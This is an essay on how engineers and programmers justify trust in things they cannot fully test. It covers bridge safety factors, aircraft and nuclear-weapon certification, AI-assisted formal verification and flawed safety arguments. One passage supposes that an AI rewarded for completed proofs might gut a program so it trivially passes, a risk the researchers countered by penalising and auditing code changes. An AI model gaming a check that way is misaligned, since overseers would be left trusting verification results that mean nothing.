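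That is also the official target, and it came from experience. ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008) explains that the code's developers analysed bridges built under the older rules and calculated that the average part had a failure probability of about 2 in 10,000. They adopted that figure because such bridges had rarely failed. These probabilities are calculated, not observed, and for some short bridges they are as high as 6 in 100, yet engineers don't consider those bridges unsafe. One likely reason is that when one girder weakens, its neighbours take over some of the load.

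*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) lists five things that safety factors are meant to cover: unexpectedly high loads, unexpectedly poor materials, imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often estimate probabilities for the first two. But as Hansson points out, it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the chance that it is itself wrong, so engineers add extra strength.

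A safety factor protects against an error only if the error is small enough. Scotland's Tay Bridge collapsed one night in 1879 under a train carrying 75 passengers. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, had assumed a maximum wind force barely a fifth of what may have struck it that night. A safety factor of 1.82 would not cover a fivefold error. Thorburn and MacArthur argue that gross errors in design or construction are the greatest danger to the public, and that too much attention to safety factors hides this.

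### Interpolation and extrapolation

Interpolating means predicting what will happen between conditions that people have already observed, and extrapolating means predicting what will happen beyond them. If 50-metre and 100-metre bridges of the same design have stood for decades, engineers are interpolating when they predict that an 80-metre bridge will stand, and extrapolating when they predict that a 200-metre bridge will.

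According to AISC (2006), Galileo described ships and obelisks that broke after builders had carefully scaled them up from successful smaller ones. Doubling every dimension of a structure multiplies its weight by eight but the cross-section of each part by only four, so the stress from its own weight doubles. If the structure carries little besides its own weight, a safety factor of 1.82 would fall to 0.91, and the structure would collapse.

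Anyone who knows this rule can allow for it, so good theory makes some extrapolation safe. The danger is an effect that the theory leaves out and that was too small to notice in earlier structures. The engineer Henry Petroski, in American Scientist (2004), describes several bridges that failed after designers had stretched a successful type. The inspector who passed the Dee Bridge in 1846 disliked its design but virtually admitted that he approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. The Dee Bridge was the longest of its type, and it collapsed the next year.

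Petroski also discusses a theory that such failures happen about every 30 years. The evidence is weak because there were only a handful of failures, and he extended the pattern to 2000 by counting footbridges that swayed but did not fall.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and fell that November in a wind of 42 miles an hour. Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941) reported on the collapse to the federal government in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*. Their first conclusion, reprinted in STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, was that the bridge could safely resist "all static forces, including wind, usually considered" in such designs. The calculation was sound for these steady forces, but it left out what happens when wind meets a deck that is already moving.

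The designer, Leon Moisseiff, used deflection theory, which accounts for how the cables of a long suspension bridge help steady its deck under traffic. This let him replace the 25-foot-deep trusses of an earlier design with girders only 8 feet deep. According to WSDOT's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, the deck's width was 1/72 of the main span's length, an unprecedented ratio.

The deck had moved up and down in the wind since its construction. On 7 November a band holding one of the cables slipped, and the deck began to twist. Each twist changed the airflow so that the wind pushed the deck further in the direction it was already turning, and this added energy faster than the bridge could absorb it. Engineers call this torsional flutter, though they still disagree about the details. To prevent it, the deck would have had to be stiffer, heavier or a different shape, because stronger steel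 alone would not have been enough.

Two suspension bridges already had longer spans, so the design was an interpolation in length. Few engineers realised that the quantities to compare were narrowness and flexibility, in which it was an extrapolation. Astronomers had made a similar mistake when they applied Newton's law to Mercury without knowing that closeness to the Sun would matter.

The engineers had less excuse than the astronomers, because wind had already wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including one at Niagara in 1889. But by the 1930s leading designers blamed those failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. The new bridge swayed visibly for months, and nobody concluded that it was unsafe. So the collapse is evidence against ignoring observations as well as against trusting calculations. Engineers kept deflection theory and added wind-tunnel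 tests of models, which the US government now requires for bridges built with federal money.

A test can fail to reveal a problem that the theory also leaves out. Before a new footbridge opened in Paris in 1999, 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to reveal dangerous vibrations. It still swayed so much on its first day that the authorities closed it, and London's Millennium Bridge had the same problem in 2000. According to Petroski, footbridge designers had not considered the small sideways push of each step. Once a bridge began to sway, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more.

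### Breaking a wing to check the calculation

Aircraft manufacturers calculate the strength of a wing and then usually test a real one. The wing must withstand 1.5 times the limit load, which is the largest load they expect in service. In February 2006, Airbus engineers bent the wings of a full-size A380. AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reports that the wing passed at the limit load, but AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* says that it broke at 145% of that load, 3.3% short of the requirement, after bending more than 24 feet.

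Both sides can use this result. The calculation was accurate to within a few per cent for an enormous new structure, and a wing that breaks at 1.45 times the worst expected load would probably never break in service. But the engineers had expected the wing to pass, and without the test they would have thought it had a larger safety margin than it did. Airbus reinforced the wing and used the measurements to correct its computer model, and regulators certified the aircraft that December.

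The test also bent the wing only once, until it broke, which reveals little about cracks that develop over many flights. In 2012 inspectors found cracks in brackets inside the wings of A380s already in service. *The Airbus A380 wing cracks*, published in The Conversation, quotes the European regulator's warning that the cracks could weaken the structure and Airbus's reply that the aircraft were safe.

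Manufacturers would like to replace more of these tests with simulation, which they call certification by analysis. According to Siemens, the American regulator accepts either a test or an analysis that tests have validated. Engineers verify a simulation by checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing its results with physical experiments. Denham (2022), in *Framework for Estimating Performance and Associated Uncertainty for Modified Aircraft Configurations*, adds that a model must be accurate throughout the range in which people will use it.

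Many models don't yet meet that standard. Juan Alonso, who helped write a NASA-sponsored guide to the subject in 2021, told Aerospace America that predictions are too inaccurate to replace flight tests in many of the situations a regulator asks about, and that nobody knows how large the errors are. The second problem is worse, because engineers could add a margin to cover an error of 10%, but they can't choose that margin without knowing the size of the error.

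Boeing once needed to show what would happen to a fuselage that hit the ground at 30 feet per second, but its test building was not tall enough. Digital Engineering's *Live from CAASE* reports that the company dropped the fuselage at 22 feet per second instead and found that its simulation matched the result. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the required crash had about 1.86 times the energy of the test. The extrapolation is reasonable if the same parts crumple in the same order at both speeds, but the match is much less reassuring if some part holds at 22 feet per second and snaps at 30.

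### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon on 23 September 1992, but every year since the mid-1990s officials have had to judge whether its weapons would work. Energy secretary Chris Wright told the Senate in May 2026 that the heads of the weapons laboratories had again certified them as reliable, as TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing* reports. At the same hearing, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, said the agency runs more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year.

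The programme, called stockpile stewardship, combines several kinds of evidence. Technicians take sample weapons apart, look for decay, and test components such as detonators. Physicists compress plutonium with ordinary explosives in an arrangement that can't start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Others simulate complete nuclear explosions on supercomputers and compare the results with records from the country's 1,030 nuclear tests.

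The laboratories decide whether all this is good enough by comparing margins with uncertainties. In a modern weapon, a first nuclear explosion sets off a larger second one. Suppose the first must release at least 5 units of energy to do this, and physicists expect it to release 8. The margin M is 3. If their uncertainty U is 1.5, then M/U is 2, and the weapon should work even if their estimate is 1.5 units too high. If ageing lowers the expected energy to 7 and raises the uncertainty to 2, then M/U falls to 1, and an error of 2 units would use up the whole margin.

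The method's weakness is that U includes only the errors somebody has thought of. The same comparison for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge would have shown a comfortable margin against steady wind. Weapon designers have also badly misjudged the size of an explosion.

It is fair to call this trust without testing. Many weapons now in the stockpile are older than any that has been detonated, and nobody has detonated one with all of their replacement parts. Physicists also used the old tests to adjust the simulation programs, so the agreement between simulations and those tests is weaker evidence than it looks and does not amount to a severe test.

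But the laboratories exploded weapons of these basic designs when they were new, and their component tests can reveal faults. They can also test some effects of aging. Scientists have made plutonium samples age more than ten times as quickly as normal by mixing in a form that decays faster. One explosion also wouldn't show much about the whole stockpile. If 5% of the weapons were defective, a test of one chosen at random would miss the problem 95% of the time.

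On balance, the United States trusts its nuclear weapons without having fully tested them in their present state, but that trust still relies on testing. It is most reasonable for weapons that remain close to a design that was exploded in a test. Each changed part makes it less reasonable, and trusting an entirely new design would mean extrapolating much further from past tests.

President Trump ordered a return to nuclear testing in October 2025, but a State Department official said in March 2026 that the government had not decided what any programme would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). That September, the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada, partly to validate the models it uses to detect other countries' secret tests (NNSA, 2026). Wright sees no technical need for nuclear explosions, though he allows that a president might want one for other reasons.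 Experts quoted in Losey's *Experts* (2025) warn that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would too, and could catch up with what it already knows.

### Whether anyone can verify a model of nature

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that models of natural systems cannot be verified, meaning shown to be true. They said this is possible only in a closed system such as formal logic, where people know all the premises. Natural systems are open, so people have to work with incomplete information. Geologists studying groundwater, for example, can measure the rock at only a few places and must make assumptions about the rest.

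A successful prediction does not show that a model is correct, because two errors can cancel out. The flow of groundwater is proportional to the rock's permeability multiplied by the slope of the water pressure. Suppose the true values are 1 and 4, and a modeller uses 2 and 2. The model gives the correct flow of 4, so measuring the flow would not reveal the errors. If a wetter climate then adds 2 to the slope, the true flow becomes 1 × 6 = 6, while the model gives 2 × 4 = 8.

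The argument mattered in practice because governments were using such models to judge whether buried nuclear waste would stay in place for thousands of years. Oreskes and her colleagues feared that officials would call a model "validated" and the public would take this to mean it was right. They thought models were most useful for challenging assumptions and showing where more study was needed.

The usual reply is that a model doesn't have to be true. In *Testing ecological models* (1996), the ecologist Edward Rykiel defined validation as showing that a model is good enough for its intended use, and the philosopher Wendy Parker has since developed a similar view. By this standard, a wing model that is wrong by 3% can be adequate if the margin is larger than that.

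This answer works well for wings, because engineers can break one and see how wrong the model was. It helps much less with the waste. The claim that a model is good enough to predict groundwater in 10,000 years is itself a prediction, and no one can compare it with the result before relying on it. A bridge is in between, because engineers choose and inspect its steel but don't choose the wind or the ground.

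### Conditions for relying on the calculation

Engineers can reasonably trust a structure that nobody has tested if:

1. The theory has passed severe tests on structures of the same kind, including some that people loaded until they failed.
2. The new design is within the tested range in every respect that might matter, including its proportions. Where it isn't, engineers have tested the new feature separately, for example in a wind tunnel.
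3. They have searched for effects that the calculation leaves out, and have explained earlier failures instead of dismissing them.
4. They know roughly how large their errors could be, and the margin would cover several of them at once.
5. Someone has checked that the actual materials and workmanship match those in the calculation.
6. People watch the structure once it is in use, and will close it if it behaves in a way that the theory did not predict.

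## What a mathematical proof shows about a real program

Bridge engineers can guard against several errors at once by adding steel, but programmers have no comparable safety margin. One wrong character can ruin a program, and the fault may show up on only one input in a billion. Interpolating between test results is also less reliable for programs than for bridges, because a program that handles the numbers 50 and 100 correctly may still crash on 80. Since the 1960s, some computer scientists have therefore tried to prove programs correct instead of only testing them on a sample of inputs.

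The modern version of this is formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a mathematical model of a system meets its specification. The proof's trusted base is everything it relies on without proving, such as the hardware, the model of the machine and the proof checker.

### Verifying a midpoint

To find a name in a sorted list, a program can look at the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat. If the remaining part of the list runs from position a to position b, the program needs the midpoint:

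m = (a + b) / 2, rounded down

Anyone who wants to verify this line must first write a specification. One candidate is that whenever 0 ≤ a ≤ b, the result must satisfy a ≤ m ≤ b, so that the program never looks outside the remaining part of the list. No proof can establish that this is the right requirement. It is rather weak, because a program that always returned a would meet it, and the search would then check the list one entry at a time.

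Next, we choose a model of the machine, which defines what "+" and "/" do. The simplest model uses whole numbers of any size, which makes the proof short. Since a ≤ b, we have 2a ≤ a + b ≤ 2b, and dividing by 2 gives a ≤ (a + b)/2 ≤ b. Rounding down can't take the result below a, because a is a whole number.

Finally, someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq. A small program called the kernel checks that every line follows from axioms, definitions or earlier lines.

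The proof covers every pair of values for a and b in a few lines. If a and b are 32-bit numbers, there are about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need 73 years to try them all.

But the program can fail on lists of roughly a billion entries or more. In the programming language Java, an ordinary whole number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. If a is 1.5 billion and b is 2 billion, the computer calculates their sum as −794,967,296 and the midpoint as −397,483,648. In 2006 the programmer Joshua Bloch reported that the search he had written for Java's standard library had contained this bug for about nine years. A textbook version that Jon Bentley had proved correct and then tested had it too, but hardly anyone at the time had lists long enough to trigger it.

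The proof was valid, but the model of the machine was wrong. With a model of 32-bit arithmetic, the checker would reject the proof at the step that adds a and b. The programmer could then change the line to m = a + (b − a)/2. The difference b − a is never negative and never larger than b, so it can't overflow, and adding half of it to a can't go past b. Even this second proof leaves a good deal to trust:

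| Part | In this example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | m lies between a and b | Assumed to be what the search needs |
| Model of the machine | 32-bit arithmetic | Assumed to match the real processor |
| Behaviour of the program in the model | a ≤ m ≤ b for every allowed pair | Proved |
| Translation into machine code | The compiler's output | Assumed, unless the proof covers it too |
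| Proof checker | The kernel of Lean or Rocq | Assumed to accept only valid proofs |

### Proofs that nobody reads

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read the proof, looked for mistakes, simplified it and used the result elsewhere, not because someone has derived it from axioms. Many published proofs turn out to be wrong, and this scrutiny is how people find the errors. Nobody, they said, would do the same for the proof of a program, which would be enormously long, dull and of no use for anything else. A programmer would therefore have little reason to believe a computer that ran for hours and printed "VERIFIED".

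They also objected that specifications of real programs would be about as long and complicated as the programs, and would keep changing. They further argued that designers who thought a system was provably right would remove its safeguards, so that when it did fail, it would fail badly. Something like this happened at Tacoma Narrows, where a better theory of suspension bridges let Moisseiff make the deck much shallower.

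In reply, Edsger Dijkstra called the paper a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages, and Leslie Lamport said that mathematicians don't decide by election whether a theorem follows from its axioms. Better proof checkers later provided a stronger answer. A checker's kernel applies the same rules to every step, however tedious the proof, and people can examine the kernel once and then use it for every proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model writes a nonsensical proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

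Mathematicians now accept some proofs that no one has read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

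De Millo and his colleagues were wrong to think that a proof needs human readers, but their objection about specifications has held up better. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state and mathematicians have studied it since 1859, whereas a large program's specification can run to thousands of lines that only its writers have read.

### The algorithm and the physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different problem in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). The word "program" can mean an algorithm, which is an abstract object, or something that makes a physical machine do things. People can prove theorems about algorithms. But whether a particular computer will behave as the algorithm requires is a question about the physical world, which logic cannot settle without observation.

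Ten computer scientists wrote a joint letter to the journal, calling the article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous. They said that no one in the field believed a proof could guarantee what hardware does. John Dobson and Brian Randell were more sympathetic, because they thought the field's public image went beyond what its experts privately believed. This difference soon mattered in a dispute over VIPER, a microprocessor that British government researchers had designed and promoted as mathematically proved. In 1991 Charter Technologies, which had bought rights to VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence over that description, but the company went out of business before a court could decide what "proved" meant.

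Fetzer's logic seems right, but it weakens the case for formal verification less than it appears to. It applies equally to bridges, which engineers design using calculations about idealised beams and then build with real ones. Formal verification replaces one doubtful claim, that a new program is right on every input, with several claims about processors and proof checkers that people have tested far more heavily. Those claims can still be false. In 1994 a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions, and no proof about a program would have revealed the fault.

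### Looking for bugs in proved systems

Several groups have checked whether Fetzer's critics were right about the value of proofs. If the critics were right, verified systems should have far fewer bugs, and any remaining bugs should be in the trusted base or in parts that nobody verified.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. Their tool generated random programs in the language C and ran each one through several compilers. If the compiled versions of a program gave different answers, at least one compiler had translated it incorrectly. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and they found bugs in every compiler they tested.

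One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its central stages preserve the meaning of the program they translate. Yang and colleagues found errors in CompCert too, all of them outside those stages. Some were in the front end, which reads the source code and was unverified at the time. Others came from the model of the machine, which left out a limit on the numbers an instruction can hold. CompCert could generate an instruction that moved a pointer by −44,432, although the processor's instruction only has room for numbers down to −32,768. The developers had relied on the next program in the chain to catch such violations, which it did.

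After the developers fixed the front end, the group tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and didn't find another case where it generated incorrect code. This was a severe test by Mayo's standard, because the same tool had found such errors in every other compiler the group tested.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems designed to keep data consistent across several computers even when some crash or messages go missing. By reading code and testing, they found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or give users wrong answers. Eleven were in the code that connects the proved part to the disk and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. In one system,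 for example, the copies of the data could disagree if the network delivered a packet twice. The developers had assumed in their proof that this would not happen.

These studies support both sides of the old dispute. The proofs seem to have removed almost all the errors they covered, and such errors are common and hard to find in ordinary systems. But users need the whole system to work, and a server that crashes because of unverified network code is as useless as one with a faulty protocol. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built a testing tool aimed at the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

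A 2017 attack on Wi-Fi exposed a weakness in a specification. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network that uses the WPA2 security standard, the phone and the router exchange four messages to agree on a key. In 2005 researchers had proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens then found that an attacker could block the phone's final message, which made the router resend its previous one. The phone then reinstalled the same key and reset its packet counter.

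The counter matters because the phone combines it with the key to make a stream of random-looking bits, and adds this stream to each message. If two messages m₁ and m₂ get the same stream s, an attacker who adds the encrypted versions together cancels it out:

(m₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ s) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The symbol ⊕ means bitwise addition without carrying. An attacker who can guess one message can now read the other. Every property in the proof still held, because the key stayed secret and both parties were who they claimed to be, but the proof had no rule about when a device may install a key.

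*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes) describes a similar recent experiment, an attack on lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of the program's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. The tester removed the theorems, so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, and had Claude look for faults. Over about 19 hours, Claude ran the program 105 million times on varied inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. That part would try to reserve an absurd amount of memory if a file's header specified it. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, and it affected every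 version of Lean 4 up to then.

Lean prevents many memory errors even in programs without theorems, which makes the clean result for the verified code less impressive. The round-trip theorem does not show that the program compresses anything, since a program that left the data unchanged would satisfy it.

### Proofs written by AI in 2026

Until recently, few people had enough expert time to verify a real program. Experts spent about twenty person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C. AI models have greatly reduced the human labor required. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote proofs about 16,700 lines of cryptographic Rust code. The Lean development has 237,000 lines, or about 14 for every line of Rust.

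Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much broader effort with the verification firm Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Many libraries come with fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed random data to the library to see if it crashes. Software combined each harness and its library into one program for a RISC-V processor, adding checks that turn hidden memory errors into visible crashes. It then generated a theorem that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no memory errors or failed checks. Claude wrote a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and the Rocq kernel checked it.

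The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* mentions one in an image decoder that appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which ordinary fuzzing would be unlikely to reach. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 160 million digits, so no amount of testing could replace the theorem.

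When Claude found a bug, it repaired the library and proved the theorem about the repaired version. An AI model that gets credit for finished proofs might "repair" a program by making it do nothing, so the researchers penalised changes to the code, logged them all and audited them.

Anthropic itself warns that verified software is not free of bugs, RBC-Ukraine reports. Each proof covers only the stated properties, inputs and assumptions, and only programs that run one thread of instructions at a time on a RISC-V processor in a modelled version of Linux. Most phones and personal computers use other processors. For their owners, the proof is strong evidence about the library's logic, but they have to assume that the version on their device behaves the same way. They also don't benefit from a repair until the library's maintainers adopt it.

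Lim and colleagues think the harnesses are a bigger limitation. They built a toy library that lets a program read a file in pieces. The library should never copy more bytes than remain in the file, but it mistakenly limits each request to the size of the whole file. The harness opens a file, reads once and closes it. On a first read the whole file remains, so the mistake does no harm, and the theorem that the harness never crashes is true. But if a program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte file and then asks for another 40, only 24 are left. The library still copies 40, and 16 come from memory outside the file. The proof doesn't cover a second read, although programs normally make them.

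They propose harnesses that can make any legal sequence of calls to a library, so that a proof would cover every program that uses the library properly. They have released such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges for AI provers. The proofs will be harder because they have to cover sequences of any length and all the state the library keeps between calls.

### The Signal proof

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a proof with a more ambitious specification. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how AI agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. The properties go well beyond an absence of crashes and include keeping messages protected before and after an attacker temporarily controls a device. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four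 weeks. People and AI models wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed each one.

The proof is about Signal's compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* adds that it probably wouldn't detect code added to the app to copy the user's messages. The same article describes seL4 and CompCert as practically "bulletproof", which is too strong for CompCert, given what Yang and colleagues found.

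DeepMind's researchers also tested their specifications by putting two old bugs back into a separate copy of Signal's code. Each time, the agents proved that the altered version was insecure. This was a sensible check, because a specification that faulty code can satisfy is not much use. People could use the same check on almost any verified program. However, two bugs are a small sample, and both were mistakes that someone had already thought of.

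According to Tom's Hardware, the DeepMind team spent most of its effort on specifications, not proofs. The team concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

### Finding the right rule

An Anthropic study from December 2026 gives some idea of how hard that question is. It concerned logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule that its programmers meant it to follow but often never wrote down. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes the set-up. The researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the code of programs with 21 known bugs and had it try four methods of finding them. In one, the model tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct, and looked for the place where the proof failed. In another, it simply reviewed the code. The researchers tried each method in two settings, with only the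 code and with the violated rule supplied as well. They ran it three times per bug and counted a bug as found if any of the runs found it:

| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

All 13 failures in the informal proofs disappeared once the researchers gave the model the rule. The model could evidently reason well enough about the code but lacked the specification. The comparison exaggerates the point somewhat, because the researchers supplied the exact rule that the code broke. Someone writing a specification for a new program has to think of every rule that matters, without knowing which one the program will break.

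The models may also have remembered some of the bugs. Without seeing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled between eight and ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. Nine of the bugs were not recognised by any model. Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest model, found five of those nine by code review, compared with ten of the other 12. So memory probably raised the scores, although well-known bugs may also be easier to find. Memory is less likely to explain the gap between 8 and 21, since both trials used the same bugs, unless reading the rule helped the model remember them.

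The study also found more than 100 new bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs are safe to run inside the system's core, and several dozen in the Rust compiler's checks. In one case the compiler accepted code that used memory the program had already freed. Ho and colleagues rely on Rust's memory rules to simplify their proofs. The bug shows that the trusted base can contain errors even in widely used tools, though it doesn't mean that the researchers' code has such a fault.

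AI models can write both specifications and proofs, but their mistakes are easy to miss. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark. Researchers asked a model to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5, or 45. The model restricted x to whole numbers from zero up. No such number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable and a checker would correctly accept the proof. In another study the paper cites, an AI agent wrote Lean statements that compiled 89.5% of the time, but only 60.5% of its statements had the intended meaning.

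Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, met the same problem with a new cryptographic system. Claude wrote the proofs largely unaided, and the work showed that the original paper had claimed a slightly stronger kind of privacy than one protocol provides. But people had to revise the definitions dozens of times. Claude sometimes confused "for every A there is a B" with "there is a B for every A at once", and it defined attackers who knew less than real ones would. A valid proof that the system resists such weak attackers may be worthless. Dalal recommends that people write the definitions by hand and leave only the proofs to AI.

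Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that someone has proved and everything the proof relies on. He argues that the label worked for seL4 and CompCert because reviewers had examined what their developers proved, other researchers had built on the results, and the developers' reputations depended on them. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described a very similar social process. Keles doubts that this process can survive now that AI may have multiplied the amount of verified software a thousandfold.

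He also points out that testing has an advantage, because a person can check a bug report by running the program and watching it fail. To check a claim of correctness, a person has to judge the specification and the model of the machine, and a mistake in either can invalidate the claim for every input. But a failed test shows only that a bug exists, and a passed test covers only the inputs tried. This advantage is therefore more a reason to test the trusted base, as Fonseca and colleagues did, than to prefer tests to proofs.

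Keles's proposal would help most where people can say exactly what they want. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula. The same difficulty affects guarantees about AI models themselves, since nobody has exactly defined most of the behaviour people want from them.

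## The chance that the safety argument itself is wrong

A proof checker can find a false step in a proof about a program, but most safety arguments combine physics, measurements and estimates that no checker can examine. If a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report contains no serious mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this assumption matters. Let X be the statement that the disaster happens, and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

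P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A). Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. Even if the report had argued that the disaster was impossible, the total would still be one in a million.

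The correction matters only when the stated probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. An extra one in a million chance of a house fire is hardly worth discussing, but the same extra chance of killing everyone, at the 2008 population of about 6.5 billion, amounts to 6,500 expected deaths. A flawed argument could also overstate the risk, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion.

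### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory may be inadequate for the purpose, as Newton's law was for Mercury's orbit. The model, which applies the theory to a particular case, may leave something out, as the engineers at Tacoma Narrows left out the effect of wind on a moving deck. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculation are all right, then

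P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

assuming that slips in calculation are unrelated to the other errors. If each factor is 99%, the argument has about a 97% chance of being sound.

To get a rough idea of how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other fields. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database, and a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff gave the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from two leading journals, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

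These figures are weak grounds for estimating the reliability of a safety report in physics. Retractions include cases of fraud and exclude flaws that nobody has noticed. Physicists who spend months checking a calculation should make fewer slips than nurses on a busy ward, and a rounding error rarely reverses a paper's conclusion. So we can't use the figures to determine whether a particular report has a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious flaw, but they make one in a billion very hard to believe.

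### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing enough energy to set off more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Nobody could safely test this, because the test itself might cause the disaster. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, calculated that it was extremely unlikely. He told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he was completely certain of this by the time of the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse by then.

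Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret 1946 report for Los Alamos National Laboratory. A fire can spread only if it produces energy faster than it loses it. Very hot air loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays, which escape through the surrounding air. The physicists calculated both rates at a range of temperatures and called the ratio of loss to production the "safety factor". This ratio fell to about 1.6 as the air reached roughly 100 billion degrees. That is less than the 1.82 that American bridge engineers traditionally required for steel in tension.

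However, no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The most energetic particles from nitrogen fusion travel about 57 metres through air, so a smaller fireball would lose much of their energy. Heating just the nitrogen nuclei in a sphere of that radius to 100 billion degrees would take the energy from splitting about 900 tonnes of plutonium, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms.

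Because measurements were missing, the physicists assumed the worst: that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided hard enough, and that every fusion would release as much energy as the most energetic plausible reaction. When researchers at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rate in the 1950s, it was lower than the physicists had assumed.

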